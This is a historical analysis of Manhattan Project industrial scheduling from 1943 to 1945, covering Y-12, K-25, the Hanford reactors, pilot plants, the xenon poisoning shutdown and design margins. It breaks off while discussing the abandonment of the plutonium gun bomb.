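In July 1943 a government-owned factory run by Allis-Chalmers was falling behind on the blowers that K-25 needed to pump uranium gas. By April 1944 the factory had a frozen schedule for 810 blowers and AAA priority ratings on $2.5 million of the work. In July 1944 it was clear that the factory would still miss the schedule, and an overriding directive did not solve the problem.

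The factory was already working entirely on the project's pumps, so it had no other customers' orders to postpone. It needed about 300 more machinists, and on August 4 the War Production Board ordered them transferred from the company's main plant. The new schedule for the remaining 4,880 blowers ran until March 1945.

When too many orders had the top rating, a supplier could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make first. In the spring of 1944 the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the project, and each contractor insisted that its own was the most important. Groves's Washington office had to schedule virtually all of the company's production for about a year.

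At other times, the project's staff had to search for supplies. They collected 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by buying two, three or four pieces at a time from warehouses around the country. In early 1944 Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, but manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery, and putting its order ahead of others would have hurt other war programs. The liaison office learned that the Navy was canceling contracts at an aircraft factory on Long Island. It stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the factory's tools and had Army trucks waiting to take them away. The project obtained all 70. During the war it acquired about 4,000 used machine tools and about 5,000 new ones, and nearly all its construction equipment came from other government projects.

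In these cases, a high enough priority rating let the project take a machine, a worker or a ton of steel from someone else, but it did not increase the total supply. The project added some capacity by buying equipment to enlarge suppliers' factories, and Tennessee Eastman trained people with only a high school education to operate Y-12. But training took time, and the new equipment had to come from the same busy manufacturers.

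The country could make these transfers because the project was small compared with the economy. At its peak it employed about 0.2 percent of the American labor force, by Wellerstein's estimate. Britain did not have the resources for a full program while it was fighting for survival, and Japan's bomb research could not keep a high priority as shortages worsened, according to Gosling.

The project used a small share of the whole economy, but it could take up a very large share of one industry. Its orders tied up all the American makers of metal bellows, and in the summer of 1944 it reserved about 95 percent of the alloy-steel machining capacity at Duriron, an Ohio valve maker. Duriron's other customers included producers of high-octane gasoline and chemicals for heavy ammunition.

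If the United States had tried to run five projects of this size at once, they would have employed about 630,000 people at their peak, or a little over 1 percent of the labor force. That total might have been manageable in a war economy, but the projects would also have needed 12,500 extra electricians instead of 2,500, and five times the output of a bellows industry that was already fully occupied with one project. Giving all five an AAA rating would not have helped, because they would have been competing mainly with each other.

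## 1943 to 1944: building the electromagnetic and gaseous-diffusion plants before their designs were settled

Contractors with a high priority rating could get motors and electricians, but they still had to start building without finished designs. According to the Manhattan District, the foundation drawings were the only approved plans on the site when Stone & Webster's crews began digging at Y-12 on February 18, 1943. At K-25, contractors built what was then the largest building in the world for a process that depended on a barrier nobody could yet make in quantity.

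Y-12's first racetrack was ready for trial within nine months, but then it broke down. K-25's first section was ready for testing even sooner after construction of its building began, but there were no barriers to put in it.

### Y-12: a deadline before a design

Groves announced in Berkeley on January 14, 1943, that he wanted the first racetrack, with 96 vacuum tanks, running by July 1, and 500 tanks delivered by the end of the year. Gosling says the schedule stunned the contractors. Each racetrack was to be 122 feet long, 77 feet wide and 15 feet high. Engineers were still changing the design of the tanks. The contractors also had to build chemical plants to prepare the uranium and recover it afterward.

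Every tank needed a source for its uranium beam and a collector. Early in 1943, planners estimated that producing 100 grams of uranium-235 a day would require about 2,000 sources and collectors. With one of each per tank, the 500-tank plant would have only a quarter of that number. Lawrence's group hoped to raise each tank's output by fitting several sources into it, but its experiments had not yet shown whether that would work.

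Lawrence, the contractors and the Army argued over the design for two more months and settled it in Boston on March 17, four weeks after crews broke ground. They left out many possible improvements for lack of time but made one large addition, a second stage of enrichment. "Alpha" racetracks would enrich natural uranium partway, and smaller "Beta" racetracks would enrich the Alpha product further. The plan now called for five Alpha tracks in three buildings and two Beta tracks in a fourth.

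The design kept changing during construction. Engineers could not produce blueprints fast enough to keep up with the builders, and equipment manufacturers kept receiving last-minute changes. Lawrence's group improved the collectors during the spring and summer, in time for the Alpha tracks. It also unexpectedly had to help design the Beta stage while the Alpha equipment was still far from perfected. Work on the Beta building began before anyone had formally authorized it.

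Starting early also made some problems harder to avoid. In the spring of 1943, crews digging foundations for the third Alpha building found badly shattered limestone that test borings had missed. A builder working in the usual order might have moved the building. But by May the neighboring buildings were well along, and the plant's operation depended on the buildings' relative positions, so the third had to stay where it was. Workers dug clay and broken rock out of huge crevices, washed the surfaces with fire hoses and poured a mat of concrete over much of the area.

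Labor was short too. Stone & Webster interviewed about 400,000 people for its work on the project. In the summer of 1943, workers were leaving Y-12 as fast as recruiters could replace them, largely because living conditions were bad.

### Doubling a plant that had not run

In July 1943 Oppenheimer, now the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimated. Even if the racetracks worked well, they might not make enough uranium-235 in time.

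Lawrence immediately lobbied for more racetracks and more beams in each tank. Groves kept the first four Alpha tracks as planned, to avoid delaying them, but allowed a four-beam source in the fifth. On September 11 he authorized an extension that more than doubled the size of the plant. It added four Alpha tracks of a revised design, all with four-beam sources, and two more Beta tracks.

Even with doubled output, the plant would need 50 percent longer to supply each bomb, because the estimated material per bomb had tripled. The four-beam sources might close the gap if they worked. Groves also suspected that Los Alamos would lower its estimate later, so he was guessing about both the plant's output and the amount of material a bomb would need.

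He approved the extension before any racetrack had run. Crews began excavating for it on November 2, one day after the original plant's first racetrack was ready for trial, so the project was committed to more racetracks before anyone knew what was wrong with the first.

### Commissioning the racetracks

That first racetrack, Alpha 1, was already four months behind Groves's July deadline. Almost 5,000 people had been hired to operate and maintain the plant, and many were learning on faulty equipment. Vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, electrical circuits malfunctioned, and operators made frequent mistakes.

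The magnets moved some of the back-to-back tanks by as much as three inches, pushing them apart and straining the vacuum pipes attached to them. Once engineers understood the cause, workers fixed the problem with heavy straps.

The magnet coils were much harder to repair. The oil that cooled them contained moisture, rust and flakes of scale from the pipes. The insulation failed and the coils shorted. After several coils failed, a committee of experts began investigating on December 4. Groves arrived on December 15 and shut the racetrack down. The committee wanted every coil returned to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, for cleaning and rewinding, and crews had to take apart and clean all the oil lines in the building.

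Dirty pipes had already stopped a smaller machine at Oak Ridge, the XAX, an experimental magnet that the Department of Energy (2013) describes as a test unit for the Alpha tracks. It was ready on August 5, 1943, but rust and scale in the cooling water for its electrical controls kept it from operating. Consultants recommended a change to the piping, and the operating company, Tennessee Eastman, took over the working magnet on August 19. Berkeley Lab mentions only a week of difficulty.

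The builders made the same change to the water systems of later machines. But they seem to have treated the rust as a water problem, and they did not clean the racetrack's oil lines well enough to prevent a similar failure three months later. Engineers can find a fault in a test unit and still not look for it elsewhere.

The next racetrack in the building, Alpha 2, was ready for drying out while the experts studied the failure. Workers circulated heated oil through its coils and gradually raised the current. The coils did not fail in the same way, and Tennessee Eastman took over the track on January 31, 1944. Even so, electrical failures and defective parts appeared faster than maintenance crews could deal with them.

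By the end of February, Alpha 2 had made Y-12's first 200 grams or so of enriched material, which contained about 24 grams of uranium-235. The plan called for 2,000 tanks to separate 100 grams a day, or about five grams a day for a 96-tank racetrack, so Alpha 2 had taken around six weeks to produce what was planned for roughly five days.

Alpha 1 returned to service in March, after six weeks of rebuilding around the clock. Crews got it running sooner by installing coils intended for a racetrack in another building. Similar units can supply one another with spare parts, a less obvious advantage of replication, but the other racetrack then needs new coils.

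The Beta building opened on March 11, 1944, and its equipment was also disappointing. It separated the beams so poorly that engineers had to redesign it completely. The Beta equipment also had a test magnet, the XBX, but workers did not complete it until November 1943, six months after construction of the Beta building began, which left little time to learn from it.

The first four Alpha tracks began running together in April 1944, four months late by Gosling's count. Their output was still well below expectations. On July 4, Groves and the contractors decided to leave the finished tracks alone because there was no time to change them. They would make some improvements to tracks still under construction, and Lawrence would put his main effort into an entirely new unit with thirty beams.

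### What the extension gained from the first plant

The extension's first racetrack began operating on July 17, 1944, a little over eight months after excavation started. The original plant had taken just under a year to get a racetrack working. The Manhattan District's dates suggest that most of the time was saved after construction, although the District uses the comparison to show how quickly crews built the extension.

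| Stage | Original plant | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Start of excavation | February 18, 1943 | November 2, 1943 |
| First track ready for trial | November 1, 1943 (256 days) | No separate date |
| First working track in operation | January 31, 1944 (91 days later) | July 17, 1944 (258 days from the start) |

Crews took almost exactly as long to get the extension's first racetrack into operation as they had taken to get Alpha 1 ready for a trial that failed, but they avoided the three months of trouble that had followed that trial. Practice may also have sped up the construction itself, because the extension's Alpha buildings were the largest at Y-12, at 543 by 312 feet.

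The engineers had also made the racetracks easier to install, partly by replacing the original oval with a rectangle. On the first tracks, workers had spent a long time grinding and fitting heavy castings inside the magnet coils, until performance tests showed that much less grinding was enough. For the extension, the coils arrived complete, filled with oil and ready to connect.

Experienced crews also moved over from the original plant. The Manhattan District calls the first Alpha building a "guinea pig" on which crews worked out their procedures and engineers found improvements for the later buildings. The builders had hoped to use it for production, but it was in effect a full-sized pilot plant.

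### K-25: a building without a barrier

K-25's basic problem was the barrier, without which the rest of the machinery was useless. It had to withstand a uranium gas that attacked nearly every known material, and even a little corrosion could plug its microscopic holes. Cracks or pinholes would let gas through without separating it. The plant also needed millions of square feet of barrier, so a few good laboratory samples were not enough.

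The planned size of the gaseous-diffusion plant had changed abruptly before detailed design began. In November 1942 the Military Policy Committee recommended a pilot plant and tentatively proposed a production plant of 600 stages. After the Lewis committee's review, the Army hired Kellogg to design a 4,600-stage plant that would produce uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235.

Kellogg's subsidiary Kellex released designs for parts of the plant knowing that unfinished research might affect them. The Manhattan District says its engineers had to check these designs under several assumptions to keep them flexible. That added design work, but it let construction proceed.

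Work on the power plant began in June 1943 and on the main building in September. The builders could do this early work without knowing which barrier would succeed. Planners wanted a U-shaped main building half a mile long, with its equipment on one level, but the ground at the site rose and fell by as much as 45 feet. Ordinary foundations would have required designing and pouring thousands of concrete supports of different lengths. The builders instead moved nearly 2.8 million cubic yards of earth to level the site, compacting the fill as was then done mainly for dams and airfields.

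Groves lowered the gaseous-diffusion plant's enrichment target before work on the main building began. In August 1943 he asked Kellex to estimate the cost and completion date of plants that would enrich uranium to 5, 15, 36.6 or 90 percent. On August 18 he chose the 36.6 percent version, though Gosling gives the new target as about 50 percent. Either way, the project dropped the upper stages of the cascade, the long chain through which the uranium passed, because they were the most troublesome, and left the remaining enrichment to Y-12. The finished cascade had 2,892 stages.

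Kellex also divided the plant so that operators could start or stop any group of six stages separately and add a building to the cascade without stopping the others. In 1942 Conant had expected no enriched uranium from gaseous diffusion until the entire plant was running. But because K-25 could now run in sections, and Y-12 could use slightly enriched feed, K-25 was worth operating when only partly finished.

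The gaseous-diffusion plant still needed a barrier, and by the fall of 1943 there were two main candidates. Columbia University's laboratory had prepared to mass-produce one despite its weaknesses, while Kellex wanted to switch to a newer one. Harold Urey, who ran the Columbia laboratory, feared that switching would destroy his staff's morale. On November 3 Groves kept both in development, taking a parallel approach to a single component.

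British specialists who reviewed the work thought that the newer barrier might be better but that Kellex would need a near miracle to meet its production schedule. Groves chose the newer barrier anyway on January 16, 1944. Three days later, cranes began lifting the main building's steel frame into place.

Only about 5 percent of the early samples of the new barrier were acceptable. A factory could have compensated by making more, but it would have had to make 20 pieces for every one it could use. Groves ordered a crash program to improve production, and by April two pilot plants for making the barrier had raised the acceptable share to 45 percent. The barrier was still not ready for the gaseous-diffusion plant, but by then the problem was one of manufacturing, which more work could plausibly solve.

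### Waiting for the missing part

Contractors had the first section of K-25 ready for test runs on April 17, 1944, although it still had no barriers. In August, Union Carbide took over part of the plant and used it as the pilot plant that the builders had not waited for, training operators and developing procedures with nitrogen in place of uranium gas.

In the meantime, between 400 and 600 people spent eight months testing the equipment for leaks, because any air that got in would react with the uranium gas and plug the barriers. The equipment also had to be kept almost as clean as an operating room, and a fingerprint on an inner surface was enough to fail an inspection.

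The contractor had finished the first 60 stages by the end of 1944. Uranium entered the plant early in 1945, and production began in March, according to the Manhattan District. The product was 1.1 percent uranium-235 in April, 7 percent in June and 23 percent in September, as operators brought more stages into use.

The months divide up very differently at the two plants:

| Plant | Construction before the first tests | Repair after the first tests | Waiting for a missing component |
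|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, original Alpha tracks | 8.5 months | 3 months until one track worked; more than 5 until four ran together | Many shortages, but no single part held up the plant for as long as the barrier |
| K-25, first section | About 7 months from the start of the main building | Leak testing and repairs overlapped with the wait | About 8 months until the first 60 stages were complete; about 10 until uranium entered |

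The K-25 waiting times are upper limits, because workers would have needed some of that time for testing even if barriers had been available. But the barrier was on the plant's critical path in the spring of 1944, and faster construction would not have produced uranium much sooner. At Y-12, faster construction could still help until November 1943. After that, supplying the existing tracks with clean oil and working coils mattered more than putting up another building.

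K-25 was less behind schedule than the barrier crisis might suggest. In August 1943 Kellex planned to reach 5 percent enrichment by June 1, 1945, and 36 percent by August 23. The plant reached 7 percent in June but only 23 percent in September, so it was about on time for the lower target and late for the higher one. Kellex made that schedule during a period of serious barrier trouble, so it does not show how soon the plant could have started with a good barrier.

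### Would pilot plants have saved time?

Builders at Y-12 called the building that housed the XAX and XBX a pilot plant during construction, so the heading "No Pilot Plants", which Time's *Atomic Age* puts over its account of the 1942 decisions, is a little too simple. But the Manhattan District admits that the building was never far enough ahead of the main plant to be more than a place for development and training. Builders didn't have to wait for the XAX before building the first racetrack, though according to Berkeley Lab, it had to work before operators could start the racetrack.

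Gosling blames the troubles of late 1943 on the lack of a proper pilot plant. The faults support that view, since a pilot plant is supposed to reveal problems like dirty oil, moving tanks and bad welds. A test unit with the same kind of coils and oil system, run for several weeks before the racetrack was finished, might well have prevented much of the three-month delay. An earlier XBX might also have avoided the redesign of the Beta stage. Operators could also have made their first mistakes in a pilot plant instead of the racetrack.

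The dates are a stronger argument for going ahead. If the builders had waited until the XAX was working, on August 19, 1943, to start Y-12's first racetrack, and construction had taken the same 256 days, the track would have been ready for trial on May 1, 1944. By then the real plant had four Alpha tracks running together, so waiting would have left the builders behind even if their first track had worked perfectly from the first day.

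Waiting for the XAX test would probably not have prevented the oil failure in the real plant, since the XAX itself did not prevent it. A full racetrack was also much larger than anything the engineers had tested. Berkeley Lab describes it as a 24-fold magnification of an earlier unit, the XA, so some faults might not have appeared until a full racetrack ran.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to pilot plants. The builders could have prepared the site, ordered materials and made most of the drawings while they waited, and they might have built a better racetrack afterward. To match the date when Alpha 2 entered service, they would have had to cut construction by three months, from 256 days to about 165. Most of the preparations would themselves have been concurrency.

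The best option seems to have been to keep to the schedule but clean and dry the oil system thoroughly before testing Alpha 1, which is essentially what the builders did with Alpha 2. This might have added days or weeks, whereas waiting for a pilot plant could have added months. Skipping the wait probably saved time at Y-12, but the builders lost much of that time by failing to check some fairly ordinary plumbing.

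The argument is different for K-25, because even a small diffusion plant needed a good barrier to run properly. If the builders had waited for the barrier results of April 1944 before starting the main building, and then taken the same 18 months to begin production, K-25 would have started in October 1945, after the war. Having a settled barrier design would presumably have made the job easier, but even if it had saved three months, production would have begun in July 1945, too late to contribute much to the first bombs.

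There was still a real argument for waiting. If the barrier had never worked, the project would have had almost no use for K-25, the world's largest building. By the summer of 1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it. The workers and equipment that went to K-25 might have produced more uranium sooner at Y-12, although more racetracks would have needed more of the electrical parts that Y-12 already lacked.

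Groves used pilot plants for the barrier, the part that most needed them. The two small plants exposed problems while a failed batch still cost little. During those months, contractors leveled the ground and put up a building that either barrier would have needed.

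## 1943 to early 1945: the plutonium reactors at Oak Ridge and Hanford

Unlike the builders of Y-12 and K-25, DuPont had a pilot plant running before its main plant was far along. The pilot plant, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, started on November 4, 1943, three months before crews at Hanford began assembling B, the first of three full-scale reactors. But X-10 was cooled with air, while the Hanford reactors used water, which DuPont had chosen more than eight months before X-10 started. B started in September 1944 and shut down within a day or two because of an effect nobody had observed at X-10.

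### Choosing a coolant before the pilot reactor ran

A reactor that makes plutonium in quantity gets very hot, so it needs a coolant, a gas or liquid that carries the heat away. Many coolants also absorb some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In the fall of 1942 nobody knew how many neutrons a graphite reactor could spare. The Metallurgical Laboratory, Compton's organization in Chicago, was considering designs cooled by helium, water or liquid metal. On October 5 Groves gave its scientists a week to decide. According to Gosling, he told them that a wrong decision was better than no decision, and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

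That fall, DuPont's engineers ranked the possible coolants, with helium first and ordinary water last. Then Fermi's first reactor had more neutrons to spare than expected, which made water practical. Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated DuPont's work with the Chicago laboratory, still worried that water would corrode the fuel or boil in the tubes. But he worried more that the helium compressors would arrive too late and that nobody could make the reactor's shell airtight. In late February 1943 he reluctantly chose water.

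His decision took away one of the main reasons for building X-10. Greenewalt had wanted an air-cooled pilot reactor because air and helium are both gases, so engineers could have applied much of what they learned to a helium-cooled plant. DuPont broke ground for X-10 on February 2, and by the end of the month the full-scale reactors were no longer going to use gas cooling. The company went ahead with X-10 because the project still needed plutonium samples, trained operators and a trial of the chemical separation process. DuPont did not have the expertise to run the reactor, so it persuaded the University of Chicago to operate X-10, an industrial plant 500 miles from the university's campus.

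Crews began excavating for the reactor on April 27 and hit a pocket of soft clay that required extra foundations. The reactor still started just over six months after excavation began, with uranium in only half of its channels.

### What engineers could learn from X-10

The schedules of the two sites overlapped so much that X-10 could influence some parts of Hanford and not others.

| Date | X-10, Oak Ridge | Hanford |
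|---|---|---|
| February 1943 | DuPont breaks ground | DuPont chooses water cooling |
| April 1943 | Excavation for the reactor begins | Work on the construction camp begins |
| August 27, 1943 | Reactor under construction | Crews break ground for B's water plant |
| October 4, 1943 | Reactor nearly complete | DuPont's head office releases B's plans |
| November 4, 1943 | Reactor starts | Work on B's site continues |
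| February 1, 1944 | Reactor running at increasing power | Assembly of B begins |
| Spring 1944 | Plutonium samples go to Los Alamos | Crews lay B's shielding and graphite |
| September 26, 1944 | Reactor still running | B begins operation |

DuPont released the plans for Hanford's B reactor a month before the X-10 pilot reactor started, so X-10 came too late to shape the basic design. Builders could still use what they had learned from building X-10 to improve their methods. For example, it led them to machine Hanford's graphite blocks at the site. Some of Hanford's operators also trained at X-10.

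X-10's chemical plant was a more useful pilot, because Hanford would use essentially the same separation process on a much larger scale. It led the designers to correct one of the extraction steps. Some accounts also credit it with reducing the planned number of separation buildings at Hanford from eight to four. That is doubtful, because Gosling reports that the plan already had four by March 1943, before X-10 had produced anything to separate. X-10 could more plausibly have contributed to the later cut from four to three, in the summer of 1944.

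An air-cooled reactor could not show how Hanford's fuel would behave in fast-flowing river water, so DuPont tested that separately. George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, had the job of looking for problems others had missed. In the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, he recalls the company's chief metallurgist telling him that the only way to check for corrosion was to set up the equipment and run it. A colleague built a test rig at Hanford with real tubes, real slugs and water from the Columbia River. Graves remembered no corrosion problem, but the flowing water made the slugs rattle, and engineers changed the tubes to hold them still. As with the barrier for K-25, a small test of the least certain component exposed a fault without delaying the rest of the plant.

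The difference in power was harder to overcome. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactors, puts Hanford's design power at nearly a hundred times X-10's. The website B Reactor puts it at more than a million times the power of Fermi's first reactor. An effect that mattered only at high power could therefore go unnoticed until B Reactor started.

### Building the B reactor

Groves had wanted DuPont partly because it designed and built its own plants, so the Army would not have to coordinate one company's designers with another's builders. This arrangement also let the designers hand over plans in pieces. In August 1943 the reactor's plans were unfinished, but engineers knew that it would use water and roughly how much heat it would produce, which was enough to start on the water plant. Crews broke ground on August 27, more than five weeks before they had plans for the reactor.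 *Hanford B Reactor Building Hazard Assessment Report* (Griffin and Sharpe 1999) dates the start of construction to June 7, probably because it counts earlier site work.

DuPont bought materials the same way. According to the Manhattan District, buyers ordered slow-to-deliver items as soon as the design was complete enough, and stored steel until crews needed it. The buyers often divided an order for similar items among several suppliers. The company issued about 47,000 purchase orders for Hanford's construction and kept design representatives at the site.

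Crews began assembling the reactor on February 1, 1944, on a thick concrete floor. They finished the base in mid-May and laid the last graphite block on June 11. They then installed the top shield and spent about two months on wiring and piping. On September 13 the construction department handed over the reactor with some minor work unfinished, and Fermi inserted the first slug.

The crews had to be unusually careful because radiation would make many parts of the reactor impossible to reach once it was running. Workers handled the graphite with gloves and vacuumed every layer. Welders needed references going back fifteen years and had to pass a test that 80 percent of applicants failed. DuPont had to find bad welds and leaking pipes before the reactor started, because it could not count on being able to take the reactor apart and rebuild it, as the builders at Y-12 could do with a racetrack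 that broke down.

DuPont put off some work that could safely wait. The design included refrigeration for the cooling water because the Columbia River would be too warm for the reactors in summer. B Reactor would first run in winter, so its builders left the refrigeration out.

A shortage of usable fuel nearly delayed the reactor. River water would corrode bare uranium, so every slug needed a sealed aluminum can. For months nobody could make enough good ones, and Gosling treats the shortage as a threat comparable to the missing barrier at K-25. DuPont and the Chicago laboratory both worked on the problem, and the project ordered a different type of slug as a backup. When production started in June 1944, only a few percent of the canned slugs were acceptable. Changes to the process raised the share above 75 percent in August and above 90 percent in September. By then Hanford had just enough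 good slugs to begin loading B.

### The separation buildings wait their turn

Hanford also needed buildings for extracting plutonium from the used slugs. Each was concrete and 800 feet long, and workers called them "Queen Marys" after the ocean liner. Operators would use periscopes and television screens to watch their remote-controlled equipment.

Crews broke ground in the western separation area on June 26, 1943, and in the eastern area on August 2. That summer DuPont lacked final blueprints and enough workers, so it halted work on the separation areas and moved its crews to the B reactor. By Gosling's account, the 1943 work on the separation areas produced only two huge holes in the ground. Serious construction began only in January 1944, and late deliveries of a crane and stainless-steel pipe then slowed it.

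The first separation building, T, was ready in December 1944, and operators began processing slugs there on December 26. Gosling says operators discharged the first slugs from the B reactor only the day before. Gerber (1993), in *Manhattan Project Buildings and Facilities at the Hanford Site*, gives November 24, which is more likely because used slugs had to sit underwater for several weeks while their most intense radioactivity died down.

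If Gerber's date is right, T was ready almost exactly when it had something to process. If DuPont had kept crews on T in 1943, the building might have been finished months earlier, but it would have stood idle. Moving them to B was the right choice, because the reactor was on the critical path and T was not. By the end of 1944, however, a further delay at T would have postponed the first plutonium.

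The crews' rehearsals helped make up for the late start. The manager of the separation plants had operators install all the equipment by remote control before the building became radioactive. If something did not fit, a worker could still walk in and fix it.

### The xenon shutdown

Operators loaded B in steps and tested it as they went. They got a chain reaction without cooling water on September 15 and with water on September 18. Late on September 26 they started production at low power. Within hours B was running at a higher power than any earlier reactor, though still at a small fraction of its design power.

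Then the power began to fall. The operators kept pulling out the control rods, which absorb neutrons, until none were left. The reactor stopped on the evening of September 27, or September 28 by Gosling's account. The next morning it started again, climbed back to about the same level, and lost power again.

Engineers first looked for a water leak or a contaminant in the water and found neither. John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with DuPont, suspected a radioactive substance because of the timing. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalls working out that the reactor must be producing one kind of nucleus that later turned into another, and that the second kind was poisoning the reaction. He checked how long each would have to last against a chart on the wall opposite his office, and found that iodine and xenon matched.

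When uranium atoms split, some of the fragments are iodine-135, which turns into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well. As it built up in the B reactor, too few neutrons remained to sustain the chain reaction, and the power fell. After the reactor stopped, the xenon gradually decayed into an isotope that absorbs far fewer neutrons. Eventually the reaction could start again, and the cycle repeated.

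Compton asked two scientists to look for the effect in other reactors. Walter Zinn ran a research reactor near Chicago at full power for twelve hours and saw the same pattern. Richard Doan checked X-10, which had by then been running for almost eleven months, and found no sign of the effect.

This makes DuPont's decision not to wait for X-10 look better. If the company had waited for the pilot reactor to start before breaking ground for B's water plant, it would have lost ten weeks and still known nothing about xenon. Running Zinn's reactor at full power for half a day before B started would have been a more useful precaution.

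Physicists had partly foreseen the danger. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile*, a Hanford technical report, notes that the designers had expected some fission products to absorb neutrons strongly and had allowed for them without knowing which ones they would be. Wheeler had worried about the problem before the reactor was built. But xenon absorbed neutrons far more strongly than anyone had reason to expect. Dale Babcock of DuPont recalls, in an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that it did so about 70 times as readily as any substance then known.

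### What the spare tubes were worth

The operators overcame the xenon by loading more uranium, which gave the reactor more neutrons. The B reactor had room for the extra uranium only because DuPont had added tubes to the Chicago laboratory's original design, filling in the corners around a circle of 1,500 to make 2,004. Some of the scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious.

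Graves usually gets the credit for the extra capacity. Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* quotes a poem in which his DuPont colleagues imagined him roaring for "stuff to spare" in case the "longhairs" (the physicists) had missed something. It also quotes Greenewalt saying that the extra capacity "saved us". A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits another DuPont engineer, Worthington, and calls a one-third margin normal practice in chemical engineering.

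Graves himself said there was "some mythology" in the story. As he remembered it, DuPont's chief engineer had announced he would accept no more design changes, but the Chicago scientists then asked for one more, which added tubes. DuPont had to agree because the plant might not have worked otherwise. Graves and Greenewalt then insisted on keeping a 10 percent safety factor on top of the new design. If Graves was right, the physicists who supposedly opposed the extra tubes were responsible for some of them.

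It is also unclear how badly B needed the extra tubes. *The Control Room* says the reactor probably would not have operated without them. But the team at Hanford calculated that, even with the xenon, B could reach about 6 percent of its design power with 1,000 tubes, 38 percent with 1,600 and 86 percent with all 2,004. Linear interpolation between the first two figures gives a little under a third of design power for the original 1,500. All three reactors together would then have produced about as much plutonium as DuPont expected from one. That would have been a severe delay in wartime, but the plant would still have been useful.

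The extra tubes were design margin, meaning capacity beyond what the calculations showed was needed. Unlike a pilot plant, margin can protect against some mistakes that nobody has found yet. That made it especially valuable at Hanford, where DuPont had to commit to a design before the physics was settled. The tubes were also much easier to include during construction than to add later to a radioactive reactor.

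Margin helps only when a plant performs worse than expected in a way that more capacity can offset. Extra tubes protected the B reactor against almost any shortage of neutrons, whether it came from impure graphite, a mistaken measurement or xenon, but they would not have helped with leaking slugs. Similarly, spare racetracks at Y-12 would not have solved the dirty oil problem, and extra stages at K-25 could not have replaced the barrier.

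Not all extra capacity gets used. DuPont expected to need at most 28,000 construction workers at Hanford but designed their camp so that it could grow, which proved wise when the workforce passed 45,000. But DuPont also built a separation building, U, that never processed any slugs. The spare tubes are famous because they turned out to be necessary, so they make extra capacity look like a better bet than it usually is.

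Even with the tubes, B did not reach full design power until February 1945, more than four months after it started. But the xenon probably did little to delay the first shipment of plutonium. Even if B had reached full power in October, T would not have been ready to process B's slugs before December. The shutdown mainly reduced how much plutonium Hanford had made by then.

### Whether the copies were faster

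DuPont built the D and F reactors to the same design as B and, according to Gerber, allowed almost no variations because of the need for speed. One of the few differences was in the water piping. D had stainless-steel piping throughout, but a shortage forced the builders of B and F to save stainless steel for places where replacement would be impossible or extremely difficult.

In July 1944 the project's leaders reviewed the progress of all three reactors, which gives a rough way to compare them.

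| Reactor | Progress in July 1944 | Loading began | Production began | Full power | Time from production to full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Nearly complete | September 13, 1944 | September 26, 1944 | February 4, 1945 | 131 days |
| D | About half complete | December 5, 1944 | December 17, 1944 | February 11, 1945 | 56 days |
| F | Less than a quarter complete, or not started (disputed) | February 15, 1945 | February 25, 1945 | March 8, 1945 | 11 days |

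*Piles of piles* dates the D reactor's start to December 11, the day after operators finished loading it, so that date may mark the first chain reaction instead of the start of production.

The clearest improvement was in commissioning. F took 11 days to reach full power, while B took more than four months. B's operators had to discover the xenon, work out how to overcome it and add fuel gradually, whereas D and F started with full loads. Even with a full load, D did not reach full power until a week after B. Perhaps the operators were still learning how to run a reactor at high power with xenon in it, and F was the first to benefit fully from what they learned.

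Construction seems to have become faster too, although the evidence is weaker. B took about 11 months from the release of its plans to its first loading. If F was a quarter complete in July 1944, crews built the rest in just under seven months, compared with about eight and a half at B's average pace. If Gosling is right that work on F had not yet begun, they built the whole reactor in seven months, about 40 percent faster than B. Both comparisons are inexact because construction does not proceed at a steady rate.

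Several things could explain the difference. F's builders had finished drawings from the start, and crews who had assembled B and D could repeat the work. The builders also faced less competition for labor as the other reactors neared completion. These dates don't show how much each factor mattered.

The separation buildings are less convincing as evidence that copies were faster.

| Separation area | Ground broken | Early progress | Finished | Processing began |
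|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (buildings T and U) | June 26, 1943 | 3 percent at the end of 1943 | December 1944 | T on December 26, 1944; U never |
| East (one building) | August 2, 1943 | 6 percent at the end of April 1944 | February 1945 | April 13, 1945 |

Crews did nearly all of the work in the western area in about 12 months and in the eastern area in nine or ten. But the western area had two of the huge buildings and the eastern area only one, so the eastern area, which was second, took longer per building. It also came later in the queue for workers, which may have hidden any gain from practice.

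DuPont did not have enough skilled workers to build everything at once, so Hanford's reactors started one after another, at intervals of 10 to 12 weeks. This let operators apply what they had learned from the B reactor, but xenon affected D and F too. Those two could run at full power because DuPont had built them with the same spare tubes as B.

Building the reactors in sequence also gave the project's leaders a chance to stop early. In July 1944, after Los Alamos gave up on its first design for a plutonium bomb, DuPont's managers met Groves and Conant to discuss whether the project still needed the F reactor. The alternative design would use much less plutonium per bomb, if it worked. Groves and Conant did not trust the estimates enough to cancel the reactor, so construction continued.

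## Mid-1944 to August 1945: the thermal-diffusion plant and the linking of the enrichment plants

When Los Alamos gave up a plutonium bomb design in July 1944, Y-12's racetracks were also producing far less than planned, and K-25 had no barriers installed. The project had very little enriched uranium for its promising uranium bomb design, and no proven bomb design that could use the plutonium its reactors would soon be making.

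### The end of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos had hoped to use the same simple gun-type design for uranium and plutonium bombs. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of the material into another, so that together they are large enough to explode. The plutonium version, Thin Man, was 17 feet long, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021), a history of the steel containers meant to save the plutonium if a test failed.

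Physicists had based the gun design on tiny samples of plutonium made with a cyclotron. When they measured larger samples from the X-10 reactor in the spring of 1944, they found too much of another isotope, plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split without being hit by a neutron. No gun could bring the two pieces of plutonium together before neutrons from these splits started the chain reaction, so the bomb would fizzle.

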